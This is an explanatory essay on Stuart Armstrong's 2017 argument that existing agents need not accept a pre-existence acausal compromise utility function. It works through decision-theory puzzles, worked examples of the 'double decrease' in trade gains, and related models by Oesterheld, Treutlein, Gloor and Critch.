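# Stuart Armstrong's case against a single acausal compromise utility function

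## What is the single compromise utility function that Armstrong argues against?

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot affect or contact each other, such as civilisations too far apart for any signal to pass between them, or two programs running in sealed rooms. Each agent predicts what the other wants and will do, and on that basis does the other a service, expecting one in return. Some theorists reason that if such agents can cooperate at all, they would ideally all drop their separate goals and maximise a single blend of everyone's, called a compromise utility function. Armstrong (2017) argued in *Acausal trade*, a sequence of eight short LessWrong posts, that agents who already exist have no reason to accept the most sweeping version of this proposal, and that practical obstacles keep real acausal trade smaller and more fragmented.

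### Trade without contact

The idea grew out of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, according to LessWrong's wiki entry *Acausal Trade*. Two players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version in which each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, defecting pays $1,000 more. Two players who reason this way therefore both defect and get $1,000 each, when they could have had $1,000,000 each by cooperating.

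Now suppose the players are two copies of one program. Neither copy can influence the other, but they run the same code on the same problem, so they will make the same choice. This rules out the two outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects. What a player should then do depends on its theory of rational choice. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, summarise the main theories as slogans. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, and since the player's choice has no effect on the copy, the player defects. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news, so the player cooperates, because that would mean the copy cooperates too. Functional decision theory tells the player to choose as it would like every instance of its decision procedure to choose, which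 also means cooperating.

Functional decision theory is also updateless, which matters a good deal for compromise. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning facts about its own situation. Suppose there are two transparent boxes, one with $1,000 in it. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the other if and only if it expected the player, on seeing the million, to leave the thousand behind. A player who reasons from what she sees takes both boxes, since the money is already there. An updateless player leaves the thousand, because having that policy leads the predictor to fill the other box. An agent's own existence is also a fact it can learn, but Armstrong stops short of saying that the agent should set that fact aside too.

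Acausal trade drops the requirement that the players be copies. According to the wiki entry, they need not resemble each other or share any goals, and neither needs direct evidence that the other exists. The entry's toy case has two kinds of agent, one whose utility function values time and one whose utility function values space. An agent that values time, in a place with plenty of space and little time, can do almost nothing for its own goal but a lot for the other kind's. If it expects agents that value space, in places with plenty of time and little space, to reason the same way, both kinds do better by serving each other's goals. Backing out at the last moment doesn't help if the partner is good enough at prediction to have foreseen it.

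In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld describes the usual way agents predict each other as mutual modelling, in which each agent adopts the policy of cooperating exactly when the other does. A naive version of this never finishes, because the first agent has to work out what the second does, which depends on what the first does, and so on. Logicians have found ways out of the loop for some programs that can read each other's code. Oesterheld relies on an easier approach, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), in which an agent cooperates because its own choice is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are choosing likewise, without modelling a particular partner. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) doubts that there is a principled line between the two approaches, because when the other agent is similar but not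 identical, working out what one's own choice implies about it raises much the same questions as mutual prediction.

### From many goals to one

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and an agent that maximises it picks whatever gives the highest number on average, given its uncertainty. To blend several agents' goals, one multiplies each agent's utility function by a weight and adds up the results:

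U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Suppose the first agent can give up 1 unit of its own utility to bring the second agent 3. It will refuse if it maximises u₁ alone, but accept if it maximises u₁ + u₂, since −1 + 3 = 2. If it gives u₂ a weight of only a quarter, it will refuse, because −1 + 0.75 is negative. A *single* compromise utility function requires every agent to maximise the same weighted sum, so each agent gives its own goals only the weight they have in that sum.

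(The weights carry more than they seem to. Multiply a utility function by 100 and it still describes exactly the same preferences, but in a sum it now counts a hundredfold. There is no neutral scale lying around on which to add up two agents' utilities.)

The other notion needed is Pareto optimality. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. This rules out wasteful outcomes but doesn't require fairness. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is not Pareto optimal, since both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation is Pareto optimal, but so is the outcome in which one player takes $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing, because any change would leave the winner worse off.

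Two quite different arguments lead from here to one utility function for everybody.

One version of the compromise is a deal made before any of the agents exist. In *Acausal trade: full decision algorithms* (2017), Armstrong imagines that each possible utility function has a representative, a "waiting soul", who negotiates before the universe begins and before it is settled which agents will exist. This extends John Rawls's veil of ignorance, since the souls don't know whether their agents will exist at all. They would agree on one combined utility function for all their future agents to maximise. Armstrong prefers weights that depend on how likely each agent is to exist, because under equal weights a utility function would keep its full weight as its agent's chance of existing shrank towards zero, then lose it abruptly. An agent that later exists is supposed to keep to the deal and disregard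 the fact that it exists. It has obligations even to agents who never came into being, because their souls also took part in the negotiation.

The other argument appeals to efficiency. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where hardly any suffering remains. She can raise her own utility by 1, or raise by 100 the utility of distant agents who also value things like art and discovery. Elsewhere, an agent devoted to art faces the reverse choice. If the two think alike, her choice to help is evidence that the other agent will help too, and she stands to gain far more from that than she gives up. Oesterheld argues that agents who cooperate but still favour their own values miss some of the gains from trade, and that to get the full gains everyone should maximise the same impartially weighted sum of utility functions. Treutlein later proved that maximising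 a common weighted sum is necessary for a Pareto optimal outcome.

Some people hold this view. Andrew Critch argued in *Acausal normalcy* (2023) that a civilisation does better to produce what the "acausal economy" values overall than to bargain with individual partners. One reader replied that ECL already implies "one optimal compromise morality", so the reader's own values should guide action only to a very minor degree.

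These arguments apply to different agents. The pre-existence deal includes every possible agent, even those that never exist, whereas Oesterheld's sum includes only agents whose decisions are actually correlated. Someone can therefore find a deal made before existence absurd and still accept the efficiency argument. The arguments partly overlap, though, because Oesterheld mentions, in support of equal weights, what people would choose before knowing their place in the multiverse. He thinks updatelessness makes this consideration somewhat more appealing.

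Armstrong was arguing against the pre-existence deal. He was not answering *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), which came out on 10 August, after his posts of 11 May to 2 June 2017. He may have come across the idea earlier, since Oesterheld had given a talk on it and circulated an *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse-wide cooperation* before publication. But Treutlein, who builds on Armstrong's model, notes that the sequence does not discuss ECL, so using it against ECL means extending it to an argument Armstrong had not addressed.

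In reading order, the eight posts are the introduction; "double decrease"; "universal utility, or selling non-existence insurance too late"; "full decision algorithms"; "trade barriers"; "different utilities, different trades"; "being unusual"; and a conclusion on theory versus practice. The title "trade barriers" is a little misleading if you want the case against a universal compromise, because that post, a follow-up to one Armstrong wrote in March 2015, is about how designers might build an agent that does not trade acausally. The objection to the pre-existence deal is in the post on non-existence insurance, and the reasons to expect limited trade are spread across most of the others.

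### The rooms

Armstrong's model has N separate rooms. With probability pᵢ, room i contains an agent that wants to maximise uᵢ. Each agent can act only inside its own room, but it can accept a lower uᵢ to raise another agent's uⱼ. The agents never interact. They are not sure that the others exist, and they may not know what the others value or how many rooms there are.

Armstrong sets aside several hard problems. The universe may well be infinite, and nobody has a settled way to rank outcomes across infinitely many disconnected regions, so he assumes N is finite (though possibly enormous). Utilities also lack a common scale, so he stipulates one by treating each uᵢ as a fixed function whose units trade one for one with everyone else's. Finally, he defines a fair deal as one that benefits both sides equally, as each measures it, so the agents don't bargain over the gains from trade.

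Armstrong also sets aside, at the start, any deal agents might have made before they existed. In the model, an agent that maximises u₁ owes nothing to u₂ just because it could have turned out to maximise u₂ instead. He notes that this is an important assumption, since dropping it might reduce the whole subject to everyone maximising one universal function. The model shows how agents trade when they have made no such deal, so it cannot count as evidence against the deal itself.

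The simplest case has two agents, both certain to exist, so p₁ = p₂ = 1. Each can raise the other's utility by giving up some of its own. An agent that has already given x units loses utility at a rate of x per further unit, so giving x units in total loses it x²/2, the area under that line. Both agents know all this, both use functional decision theory, and their positions are symmetric, so they give each other the same amount.

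| Each gives | Each pays | Each receives | Net gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.125 | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The best size of gift is 1, because enlarging both gifts makes each agent better off up to that size and worse off beyond it. Each agent loses 1/2 by giving, gains 1 from the other's gift, and ends up 1/2 better off than without trade. This is still a prisoner's dilemma. An agent that received a gift of 1 and gave nothing would gain 1, and its partner would lose 1/2, which is why a causal decision theorist in either room would give nothing.

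The symmetry also settles how the agents divide the gains from trade. If the first agent gave only 0.6 while the second gave 1, the first would gain 0.82 and the second 0.1. Both would still do better than with no trade, and the basic idea of acausal trade doesn't rule out such a split, but it violates Armstrong's equal-benefit rule.

So far the example fits both Armstrong's view and the case for a compromise utility function. For an agent whose goal is to maximise u₁ + u₂, a gift of x adds x to one term and subtracts x²/2 from the other, and x − x²/2 is also greatest at x = 1. A self-interested trader and this agent would therefore act the same way in either room. Their behaviour differs if each agent exists with the same probability below 1. The trader then has reason to give less to a partner who may not exist, while an agent bound by the waiting souls' bargain still gives 1.

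## Why would an existing agent refuse a deal made before anyone existed?

An agent in one of the rooms has the same utility function as the soul that bargained for it, but they disagree about the gift because the agent also knows that it exists. Armstrong argues that once the agent exists, the deal has nothing to offer it. He compares the deal to insurance against never having existed, which can only reach people who already exist and so no longer need it. He uses Newcomb's problem to reach this conclusion, because the case for honouring a pre-existence deal looks a lot like the case for functional decision theory. He thinks the resemblance is superficial.

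### Too late to commit

Newcomb's problem is the same as the earlier two-box puzzle, except that the box that may hold the million is closed, so the player can't see whether the predictor, known as Omega, has filled it. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes and usually finds the closed one empty, while a "one-boxer" leaves the thousand and gets the million.

For Armstrong, the most damning flaw of causal decision theory here is its instability. An agent that follows the theory and knows it will face Newcomb problems will rewrite itself as a one-boxer if it can, because one-boxers make more money. But it will one-box only when Omega makes its prediction after learning of the change, since the change cannot cause earlier predictions. An agent that understands correlations as functional decision theory does would see that the earlier predictions are also correlated with its choice, and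 would one-box in those cases too because it makes more money that way.

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) introduced a game in which Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the player for $100. On heads, it pays her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average (half of $10,000 minus half of $100). After tails, paying just loses her $100. Nesov stipulates that the player first hears of the game after the coin has come up tails, so she could not have signed a contract or made a promise beforehand. According to LessWrong's *updateless decision theory* entry, causal and evidential decision theorists both refuse to pay at this point, although both would have seen the value of agreeing if asked before the toss.

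Armstrong imagines an agent that understands the correlations but has not yet rebuilt its decision-making. If it faces Newcomb's problem, it gains by rebuilding on the spot. In the counterfactual mugging, it would have gained by rebuilding yesterday, but today it would only lose $100. He says there may be arguments from symmetry or "rationality" for paying, but none from profit. He then replaces the coin flip with arithmetic, so that Omega asks for the money because 17 × 19 is 323. Someone who hasn't worked out the product could commit to paying while in doubt, but surely it is more sensible to work it out.

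Armstrong thinks that any reasonable agent will commit early to paying counterfactual muggers, and will be right to. But no agent can commit before it exists. Omega might tell you that you had a 50–50 chance of being born with radically different values, which you find stupid. You have no profit motive to serve those values now, and you never had one.

An ideal agent might commit to a policy in its first instant of running, before observing anything. If it could turn out to be any of several copies in different places, it would do well to choose a policy that serves all of them, in proportion to its chance of being each. But it already has its utility function by then, so it can insure itself against being a copy in a bad place but not against having different values. The post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* recasts this family of theories as cooperation with one's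 past self. On that reading, an agent has no past self to cooperate with in a deal made before it existed.

### Waiting souls and existing souls

Armstrong also puts the disagreement into mathematical form. Agents A₁ and A₂ exist with probabilities q₁ and q₂, and q₁₂ is the probability that both do. The waiting souls agree that whichever agents turn up will maximise

q₁u₁ + q₂u₂

A₁ then raises u₂ until one more unit of it would reduce u₁ by q₂/q₁ units, and A₂ raises u₁ until one more unit of it would reduce u₂ by q₁/q₂ units. If the probabilities are equal, both limits are 1, however unlikely the agents are to exist.

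The alternative is what Armstrong calls existing souls. They bargain in the same way, but each cares about its utility function only if its agent exists at some point. To express this he multiplies each uᵢ by an indicator Iᵢ, which is 1 if Aᵢ exists and 0 if it doesn't:

I₁u₁ + I₂u₂

A₁ knows that it exists (I₁ = 1), so the chance that A₂ also exists (I₂ = 1) is q₁₂/q₁, and A₁ stops giving when the marginal cost reaches that value. If only one of the two can exist, q₁₂ is zero and A₁ gives nothing. The deal made before anyone existed would still require A₁ to give 1, at a guaranteed loss of 1/2. This is the same problem as counterfactual mugging, except that the chance event is which agent comes to exist instead of a coin toss.

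In the earlier example, a gift of x lowers the giver's utility by x²/2. Here each agent exists independently with probability q. Armstrong doesn't compare the two deals before and after existence, but the comparison follows from his model. Under the waiting souls' deal, every existing agent gives 1, which lowers its own utility by 1/2. Before existence, A₁'s soul has probability q of receiving a gift and probability q of losing 1/2, so the deal is worth q/2. Once A₁ exists, the loss is certain but the gift still has only probability q, so the deal is worth q − 1/2. The table shows the values for q = 0.4.

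| Deal | Each existing agent gives | Worth before existence, if the soul cares about all worlds | Worth before existence, if it cares only about worlds with its agent | Worth to an agent that exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting souls | 1 | +0.2 | −0.04 | −0.1 |
| Existing souls | 0.4 | +0.128 | +0.032 | +0.08 |

If q is above 1/2, an existing agent prefers the waiting souls' deal to no deal. But it never prefers that deal to the existing souls' deal, which is better for it by (1 − q)²/2. This difference is zero only when existence is certain.

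The −0.04 fits Armstrong's insurance metaphor poorly. A soul that cares about u₁ only in worlds containing A₁ refuses the deal even before anyone exists, and its −0.04 is the later −0.1 multiplied by the 0.4 chance of existing. Offering the insurance earlier would not have changed its answer. The decision depends on whether the agent (or its soul) cares how things go in worlds where the agent is absent.

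### Where the refusal gives way

Armstrong allows some exceptions. Suppose someone had simulated both candidates in advance and let them negotiate. Signing would benefit the simulations but not the agent who later exists, so an agent that can't tell whether it is a simulation may gain by signing. He also grants that a large network of agents committed to the deal and to enforcing it would give outsiders a reason to comply. The outsiders would again be acting for ordinary profit, so he doesn't count this case against his argument.

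The remaining exception is modal realism, the view that other possible worlds are as real as ours. If it is true and we care what happens in worlds where we never existed, we should want deals with their inhabitants. Armstrong classes such deals as ordinary acausal trade because he sees no philosophical difference between another world and a causally disconnected part of this one.

Armstrong ended the sequence by conceding that a pre-existence deal is still "a possible option", which is consistent with his argument. He points out that an agent that hasn't accepted the deal will never find a reason to do so, and that humans, who aren't ideal functional decision theorists anyway, need not accept it for themselves or for the agents they build. But an agent that already honours the deal, and cares about worlds where it doesn't itself exist, has no reason to leave. Instability was an argument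 against causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem, but refusing and honouring the deal are both stable, so that argument doesn't apply to either.

### The updateless reply

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the post that first described updateless decision theory, sets out a way of choosing in which it is never too late for an agent to act as it would have committed to acting beforehand. The agent is a program, S, with a list of other programs that stand for possible worlds and preferences about how all of them run. When S receives an input, it works out how every world on the list would run under each answer it might give to that input, including the worlds that the input seems to rule out. It then picks the answer with the best overall result. In Dai's version of the mugging, the agent starts with $100. If it pays, it has nothing in one world and $10,100 in the other,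 an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it has $100 in both.

Suppose A₁ is that agent, and its list includes worlds where A₂ exists and A₁ doesn't. If A₂ makes its gift in those worlds only if it predicts that A₁ would have done the same, then A₁'s policy affects those worlds, and honouring the waiting souls' deal is worth q/2 to A₁ after all.

In *SUDT* (2014), a simplified updateless theory, Benya Fallenstein argues that a version of you that never has any experiences still exists as a Turing machine, an abstract computation, and that its choices still affect the real world. Suppose Omega tossed its coin in the distant past and would have made the sky green if the coin had landed the other way. Everyone who ever lived has seen a blue sky, so nobody could ever have committed to paying while still unsure of the result, and by Armstrong's reasoning nobody should pay. But if the sky had turned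 green, the blue-sky people would have been merely possible, and Omega would have been predicting their answer. If they refuse because they reason "I have experiences, so I exist", the real people under the green sky lose $10,000 each.

I find this persuasive about influence.

The updateless procedure does not settle whether A₁ cares about the worlds it influences. The people under the green sky are versions of the same people and want the same things, whereas A₂ wants something different from A₁, and A₁ is not in A₂'s world to receive anything. A₂ can build cathedrals in a world without A₁ if A₁ wants cathedrals to exist, but it can do nothing there for an A₁ that wants only its own comfort. Even an agent that loves cathedrals may care only about those in the actual world. *Towards a New Decision Theory* leaves this to the agent's preferences, although Dai suggests taking all mathematical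 structures as the default list of worlds. An agent can therefore follow the updateless procedure exactly, leave the worlds where it does not exist off the list, and refuse the deal.

Within Armstrong's model, an agent's behaviour doesn't show whether the dispute is about rationality or about what the agent cares about. An agent that updates on its own existence ranks every deal in the same order as an agent that never updates but cares only about worlds containing itself, as the values −0.1 and −0.04 illustrate.

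They rank deals alike only because nothing the agent decides affects whether it exists. When a decision does affect that, updating can go badly wrong. Suppose Omega wakes a woman in the year 2100 and hands her a button that will hurt her if she presses it. Omega does this only if humanity has flourished and Omega predicted that she would press, or if humanity has died out and Omega predicted that she wouldn't. If she naively treats having the button as evidence, she should press it, because if she presses, humanity has almost certainly flourished. But pressing does nothing for humanity and only affects which circumstances lead to her holding a button and whether she gets hurt. This is a good reason not to update on one's existence as a general rule, but it doesn't apply to the rooms, where A₁'s choice doesn't change q.

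Appealing to success doesn't help much either. Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* explains that Yudkowsky and Soares judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. Suppose exactly one of A₁ and A₂ will exist, each with probability 1/2. Whichever exists ends up 1/2 worse off by honouring the waiting souls' deal than by refusing. Yet averaged over both possible worlds, u₁ and u₂ are each 1/4 higher if both agents would honour it. Whether the deal is good for A₁ again depends on whether the world without A₁ counts.

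### Whose probabilities?

An agent that does care about such worlds still needs to know how likely they were. In the ordinary mugging, the player uses a probability of 0.5 because, as *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* points out, Omega told her that the coin was fair. No such coin toss chose among all possible utility functions, so the agents have no given probability to use. If A₁ thinks it was twice as likely to exist as A₂, and A₂ thinks the reverse, each will stop at a gift of 1/2. A₁ will maximise 2u₁ + u₂ and A₂ will maximise u₁ + 2u₂. Both are keeping to the deal as they understand it, but they no longer share a single utility function.

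Armstrong himself raised the lack of a common prior and asked how hard agents must work to avoid dealing with logically impossible partners. For example, an agent that could have existed only if 17 × 19 were 325 presumably has no say in the deal, but other agents have to do the multiplication to rule it out.

Lukas Gloor was more sympathetic to the general idea but found a similar problem. In *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (2018), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he discusses an updateless version of MSR, an earlier name for ECL. His first example is two brothers sharing a pizza. Before either knows who will be hungrier, they would do better to agree that the hungrier one gets more than to split it evenly, even though an even split seems fair. An updateless brother sticks to that agreement even when he turns out to be less hungry.

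The brothers could have made the agreement in the past, but Gloor sees no true original position for agents across a multiverse, short of going back to a "logical prior" that he admits he doesn't understand. Even someone who has hardly thought about the deal will have a rough idea whether her values would gain or lose from it. If she commits because she expects to gain, her commitment isn't evidence that agents without that expectation will commit too.

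This problem is acute for Armstrong's waiting souls, because each knows which utility function it represents. Suppose A₁ exists with probability 0.8 and A₂ with probability 0.4, with the same costs as before. Under the probability weights that Armstrong prefers, A₁ gives 0.5 and A₂ gives 2. Before either exists, this deal is worth +0.7 to A₁'s soul and −0.4 to A₂'s, even if both care about all worlds. With equal weights, both give 1, and the deal is worth nothing to A₁'s soul and +0.6 to A₂'s. Some weights in between benefit both souls (giving u₂ four-fifths of the weight of u₁, for instance), but the souls would have to bargain over them, each knowing whom a given choice favours.

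Gloor doubted that people could carry out an updateless compromise after learning that they were on the losing side, and he thought MSR was hard enough without one. But he thought it might be reasonable to commit now to acting as if one had committed earlier, in case further thought shows that an earlier commitment would have been rational. Armstrong's existing agent could accept this and still refuse the deal, because there was no earlier time at which it could have committed.

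## What limits who can trade acausally?

An agent that refuses the pre-existence deal can still trade for profit with agents it expects to exist. Its gains depend on how confident it is that they exist and how confident they are that it exists. Armstrong argues that these doubts compound, because when agents expect fewer partners, each remaining partner also gives less. He calls this the double decrease.

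### The double decrease

Take the two rooms again, with each agent existing independently with probability q. If both agents follow a policy of giving x, an existing agent can expect to gain

qx − x²/2

This is greatest at x = q. So each agent gives q, loses q²/2 by doing so, and expects q × q = q² in return, for a net gain of q²/2.

| q | Each gives | Each pays | Each expects to receive | Net gain for each |
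|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Halving q halves the chance of having a partner and also halves what a partner gives, so the gain falls to a quarter. (Under the waiting souls' deal both agents would give 1 in every row, which is why Armstrong finds no double decrease there.)

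q can also reflect doubts about what the other agent values, whether it will defect, or whether the negotiation will break down. These have the same effect as doubt about its existence, provided the other agent has similar doubts. If four unrelated obstacles each rule out one partner in five, q drops to about 0.41 and the trade keeps only a sixth of its value.

Armstrong also worked out a case with three agents, all certain to exist, in which losing a partner does not always cause a double decrease. Each agent gives 1 to each of the others, losing 1/2 per gift, and receives 1 from each, for a net gain of 1. With n partners the net gain is n/2, so losing one of two partners only halves it. A double decrease requires what Armstrong calls synergy between the partners' values, meaning that an agent can serve them together with a smaller loss of utility than if it served them separately. At the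 extreme, a single gift of x would raise both partners' utilities by x while still reducing the giver's by x²/2. Each agent would then give 2, lose 2 and receive 4, for a net gain of 2. With only one partner its net gain would be 1/2, so losing half its partners would reduce its gain by three-quarters.

### Values that trade badly

Armstrong's ideal trade is between an agent that likes staples and an agent that likes green things. Both give up almost nothing by making green staples. A third agent that likes blue things could make a similar trade with the staple lover, but not with the green lover, because a staple can't be entirely green and entirely blue.

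An agent that wants green and an agent that wants blue compete only for resources, so with infinite resources both could have all they wanted. An agent that wants more green and one that wants less green are more strongly opposed. Each would rather the other did nothing than pursue a blend of their two goals, so either can offer little more than holding back. Armstrong's more serious example is an agent that values human flourishing and one that values human suffering.

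Other values are hard to promote from a distance, even for a willing partner. Suppose an agent wants as many named nodes as possible in a network where every node knows the name of every other. This goal is easy to describe, but a distant partner can't help by building a second network, because its nodes can never learn the names in the first. Agents that care about averages are nearly as hard to help. A partner can create more happy people for an agent that wants as many as possible, but if the agent wants the highest average happiness, a distant civilisation full of decent but unremarkable lives may be a loss.

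Agents with diminishing returns fall in between. An agent that counts *unique* flourishing humans, for instance, gains nothing from a second copy of someone, and copies become likely once enough people exist. The value of trade to such an agent depends on more than the expected number of partners. If utility grows with the square root of the help received, a one-in-a-hundred chance of a hundred helpers is worth only a tenth as much as one certain helper (0.01 × 10 = 0.1), whereas the two would be worth the same if every unit of help counted equally.

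### Agents nobody expects

An acausal partner knows nothing about any particular agent it might trade with. It may know how often life evolves, and it may have run some simulations, but an unusual agent can't announce itself and ask for more trade. Armstrong points out that if an agent's type might be either vanishingly rare or fairly common, the agent's own existence is evidence that its type is common. But only agents of the same type have this evidence, and they make poor partners if they already want the same things.

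Trade in the rooms example can be very lopsided. Suppose A₁ exists with probability 0.01 and A₂ with probability 0.9, and both bargain as existing souls. A₁ gives 0.9, the probability that A₂ exists, and loses 0.405 by doing so. A₂ gives 0.01, so A₁ expects to get back only 0.009. An agent that trades only when it comes out ahead will refuse. Armstrong notes that such agents make the double decrease worse, because they turn down deals that less calculating agents would accept. If A₁ gave 0.05 and A₂ gave 0.01, both would still benefit, but by less than 0.01 each.

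An agent nobody expects also has less reason to cooperate. Armstrong imagines that humans all share one utility function and appoint one person, a "utility-dictator", to decide for everyone. By coincidence that person is you, and your decision theory has no connection to anyone else's. Agents elsewhere have decided how to treat humanity by thinking about ordinary humans, so humanity loses nothing if you stop giving those agents anything. Humanity can't plan on this, because outsiders could predict the plan. But if such unusual deciders are common enough, partners can allow for them on average without foreseeing any particular one, and will give everybody less.

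A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* (2026), a post defending such trades, makes the point much more strongly. In the post's example, a student of history learns that a past civilisation would pay to have apples in particular places. She leaves an apple in the right spot, hoping the civilisation's descendants will donate to her favourite charity. The commenter replies that an acausal trader has no historical record to go on. Perhaps one civilisation in 10¹⁰⁰ cares where apples go, none of them knows the trader exists, and half of them might want the apple somewhere else.

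The post's general answer to uncertainty is that agents should do less for others when a return is less likely, as the agents in the rooms do when q is small. This works less well against the commenter's last point, that an agent may not be able to tell whether a stranger wants more green or less. Painting something green then has an expected value of zero to that stranger, so there is nothing to trade, however little effort the painting takes.

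### Terms, threats and refusals

Even agents that expect each other to exist may disagree about terms. If each insists on giving less than the other, they won't trade. Armstrong expects agents with the broadest idea of what counts as fair to belong to the largest networks, though they will probably gain less from each partner.

Any agent can end up with a bad bargain, but some also have to worry about extortion, because a distant agent can threaten only those whose utility it can lower. An agent whose utility is the number of staples is safe, since the worst a distant agent can do is make none. But an agent that hates suffering is vulnerable, because a distant agent can threaten to cause more of it unless its demands are met.

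Designers could build agents that ignore acausal offers, as in "trade barriers". The more of these agents the others expect, the smaller the trade network becomes, and the double decrease then reduces what the remaining members give.

In 2015, soon after first suggesting this, Armstrong asked whether he had just slapped "massive tariffs" on the whole acausal trade network. He had vaguely assumed until then that all agents might turn themselves into acausal traders. One commenter doubted that people were doing much of this trade anyway, or that many would change their estimates by much. The commenter added that a better understanding of what other agents might do could even increase trade in the medium term, and that in the long run everyone presumably figures everything out regardless. Another suspected that nobody yet had the mutual knowledge that serious acausal trade requires. These doubts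 seem right about the effect of the post itself, since distant agents can't read LessWrong. Any tariff depends on how many designers elsewhere have the same idea and want to use it.

### Several networks, one or none

Armstrong considers several outcomes possible. Agents might partly join several networks at once, for different reasons. Alternatively, the double decrease or threats between networks might make it almost always better to belong to just one. He also thinks it possible that no acausal trade happens at all, if every existing agent is unusual enough and their values are distinct enough.

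The double decrease is an awkward argument for fragmentation in particular. It shrinks a network whose members doubt each other, but it also implies increasing returns, which give agents a reason to join a bigger network.

At the end of the sequence, Armstrong concedes that the number of possible agents could be so absurdly high that a lot of acausal trade happens anyway. He thinks the number probably has to be that high to make up for the guesswork involved when "all the other agents exist only in our heads".

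Whether having more possible partners helps an agent depends on how much it must give up to serve many at once. Suppose an agent has ten possible partners, each existing with probability 0.1, so it has one partner on average. Different ways of extending Armstrong's cost rule to many partners give very different results.

| What giving costs | Net gain for each agent |
|---|---|
| Each partner needs a separate gift, costing x²/2 | 0.05 |
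| All gifts come from one budget, and a total of x costs x²/2 | 0.005 |
| One gift of x serves all ten partners and costs x²/2 | 0.5 |

One partner certain to exist would bring a gain of 0.5. With separate gifts, n possible partners that each exist with probability q bring nq²/2, so a million partners, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of existing, bring as much as one certain partner. But this holds only if helping the millionth partner takes no more resources than helping the first. If all the gifts come out of one budget, the gain is q²/2 however many partners there are, so even Armstrong's absurdly high number of them wouldn't increase it. Having many possible partners can sustain trade only if their values overlap, or at least don't require the same resources.

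### Other kinds of diminishing returns

The cost x²/2 was a convenient choice, and Treutlein checked what happens under other cost functions. His model has a very large number of agents of two types, each with resources to divide between the two types' values. Each agent believes that any given other agent has probability b of being the opposite type. As b falls, each agent expects fewer trading partners, because it thinks more of the others share its values. The types settle on the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over what they would get without a deal. This treats them alike because their positions are symmetric.

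In one example utility is the square root of the resources spent on it, so quadrupling the resources doubles the utility. In another it is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount. Treutlein connects the logarithmic example to "Paretotopia", Eric Drexler's idea of a situation in which getting the gains from cooperation at all matters far more to everyone than the size of their own share. Treutlein's formulas give these gains over no trade:

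| Belief in the other type (b) | Square root | Logarithmic, 100 units of resources | Logarithmic, 10⁹ units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |

The square-root column shows the double decrease. When b is small, the gain is close to half the square of b/(1 − b), which is very nearly Armstrong's q²/2. With logarithmic returns and a billion units, the gain is roughly proportional to b/(1 − b), so most of the second decrease disappears.

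Partners are equally scarce with square-root and logarithmic returns. The difference comes from how much good a small gift does. At b = 1/10 with square-root returns, each type gives the other about 1.2% of its resources, which does 11% as much for the recipient's values as giving everything would. With logarithmic returns and a billion units, each type gives away a tenth. This lowers what the giver achieves for its own values by about half a per cent, but does 89% as much for the recipient's values as giving the whole billion would.

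Another of Treutlein's examples shows that rarity alone doesn't exclude an agent from trade. Three-quarters of agents are of one type and a quarter of the other, returns follow the square root, and everyone holds the same beliefs about the proportions. In a bargain weighted by how common each type is, the rare type gains about 55% and the common type about 23%. The gains shrink when each type believes it is more common than others believe it is, as Armstrong's unusual agent does once it has updated on its own existence. The example assumes that everybody knows what the rare type wants and that all agents start from a common prior. Treutlein warns that dropping the common prior could shrink the gains further or break the analysis completely.

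### Can reasoning replace guesswork?

Andrew Critch argues in *acausal normalcy* that civilisations can get around the problem of modelling partners by writing proofs about each other instead of simulating each other. He says proofs take much less computation and avoid the regress in mutual modelling.

One of his tools is Payor's lemma, a result in logic. Let x be the statement "we all cooperate", and suppose that each agent cooperates if it can prove the conditional "if x is provable, then x is true". Any proof of x would also give a proof of this conditional, because a conditional is true whenever its second half is. The agents would then cooperate, which would make x true. So if x is provable, then x is true. The agents can prove this conditional by the same argument, so they cooperate.

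The argument assumes that every agent follows this policy and that the others know it. A proof can therefore replace a simulation, but it doesn't tell an agent which other agents exist. One reader of *acausal normalcy* made the related complaint that without simulations, an agent can cooperate only with those whose decisions are already tied to its own, and the point of simulating was to create such ties. The same reader admitted that it may be hard to simulate an agent about which you can prove nothing. Another critic objected that searching for proofs is intractable and that nobody knows how to extend the method far beyond toy prisoner's dilemmas.

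Critch's other suggestion, that a civilisation produce what the "acausal economy" values overall, addresses the double decrease more directly, because many others would then reward the same effort. The gift that serves all ten partners in the rooms example works the same way. The gain becomes (nq)²/2, which still falls with the square of the expected number of partners, nq, but the low probability that each partner exists no longer matters in itself.

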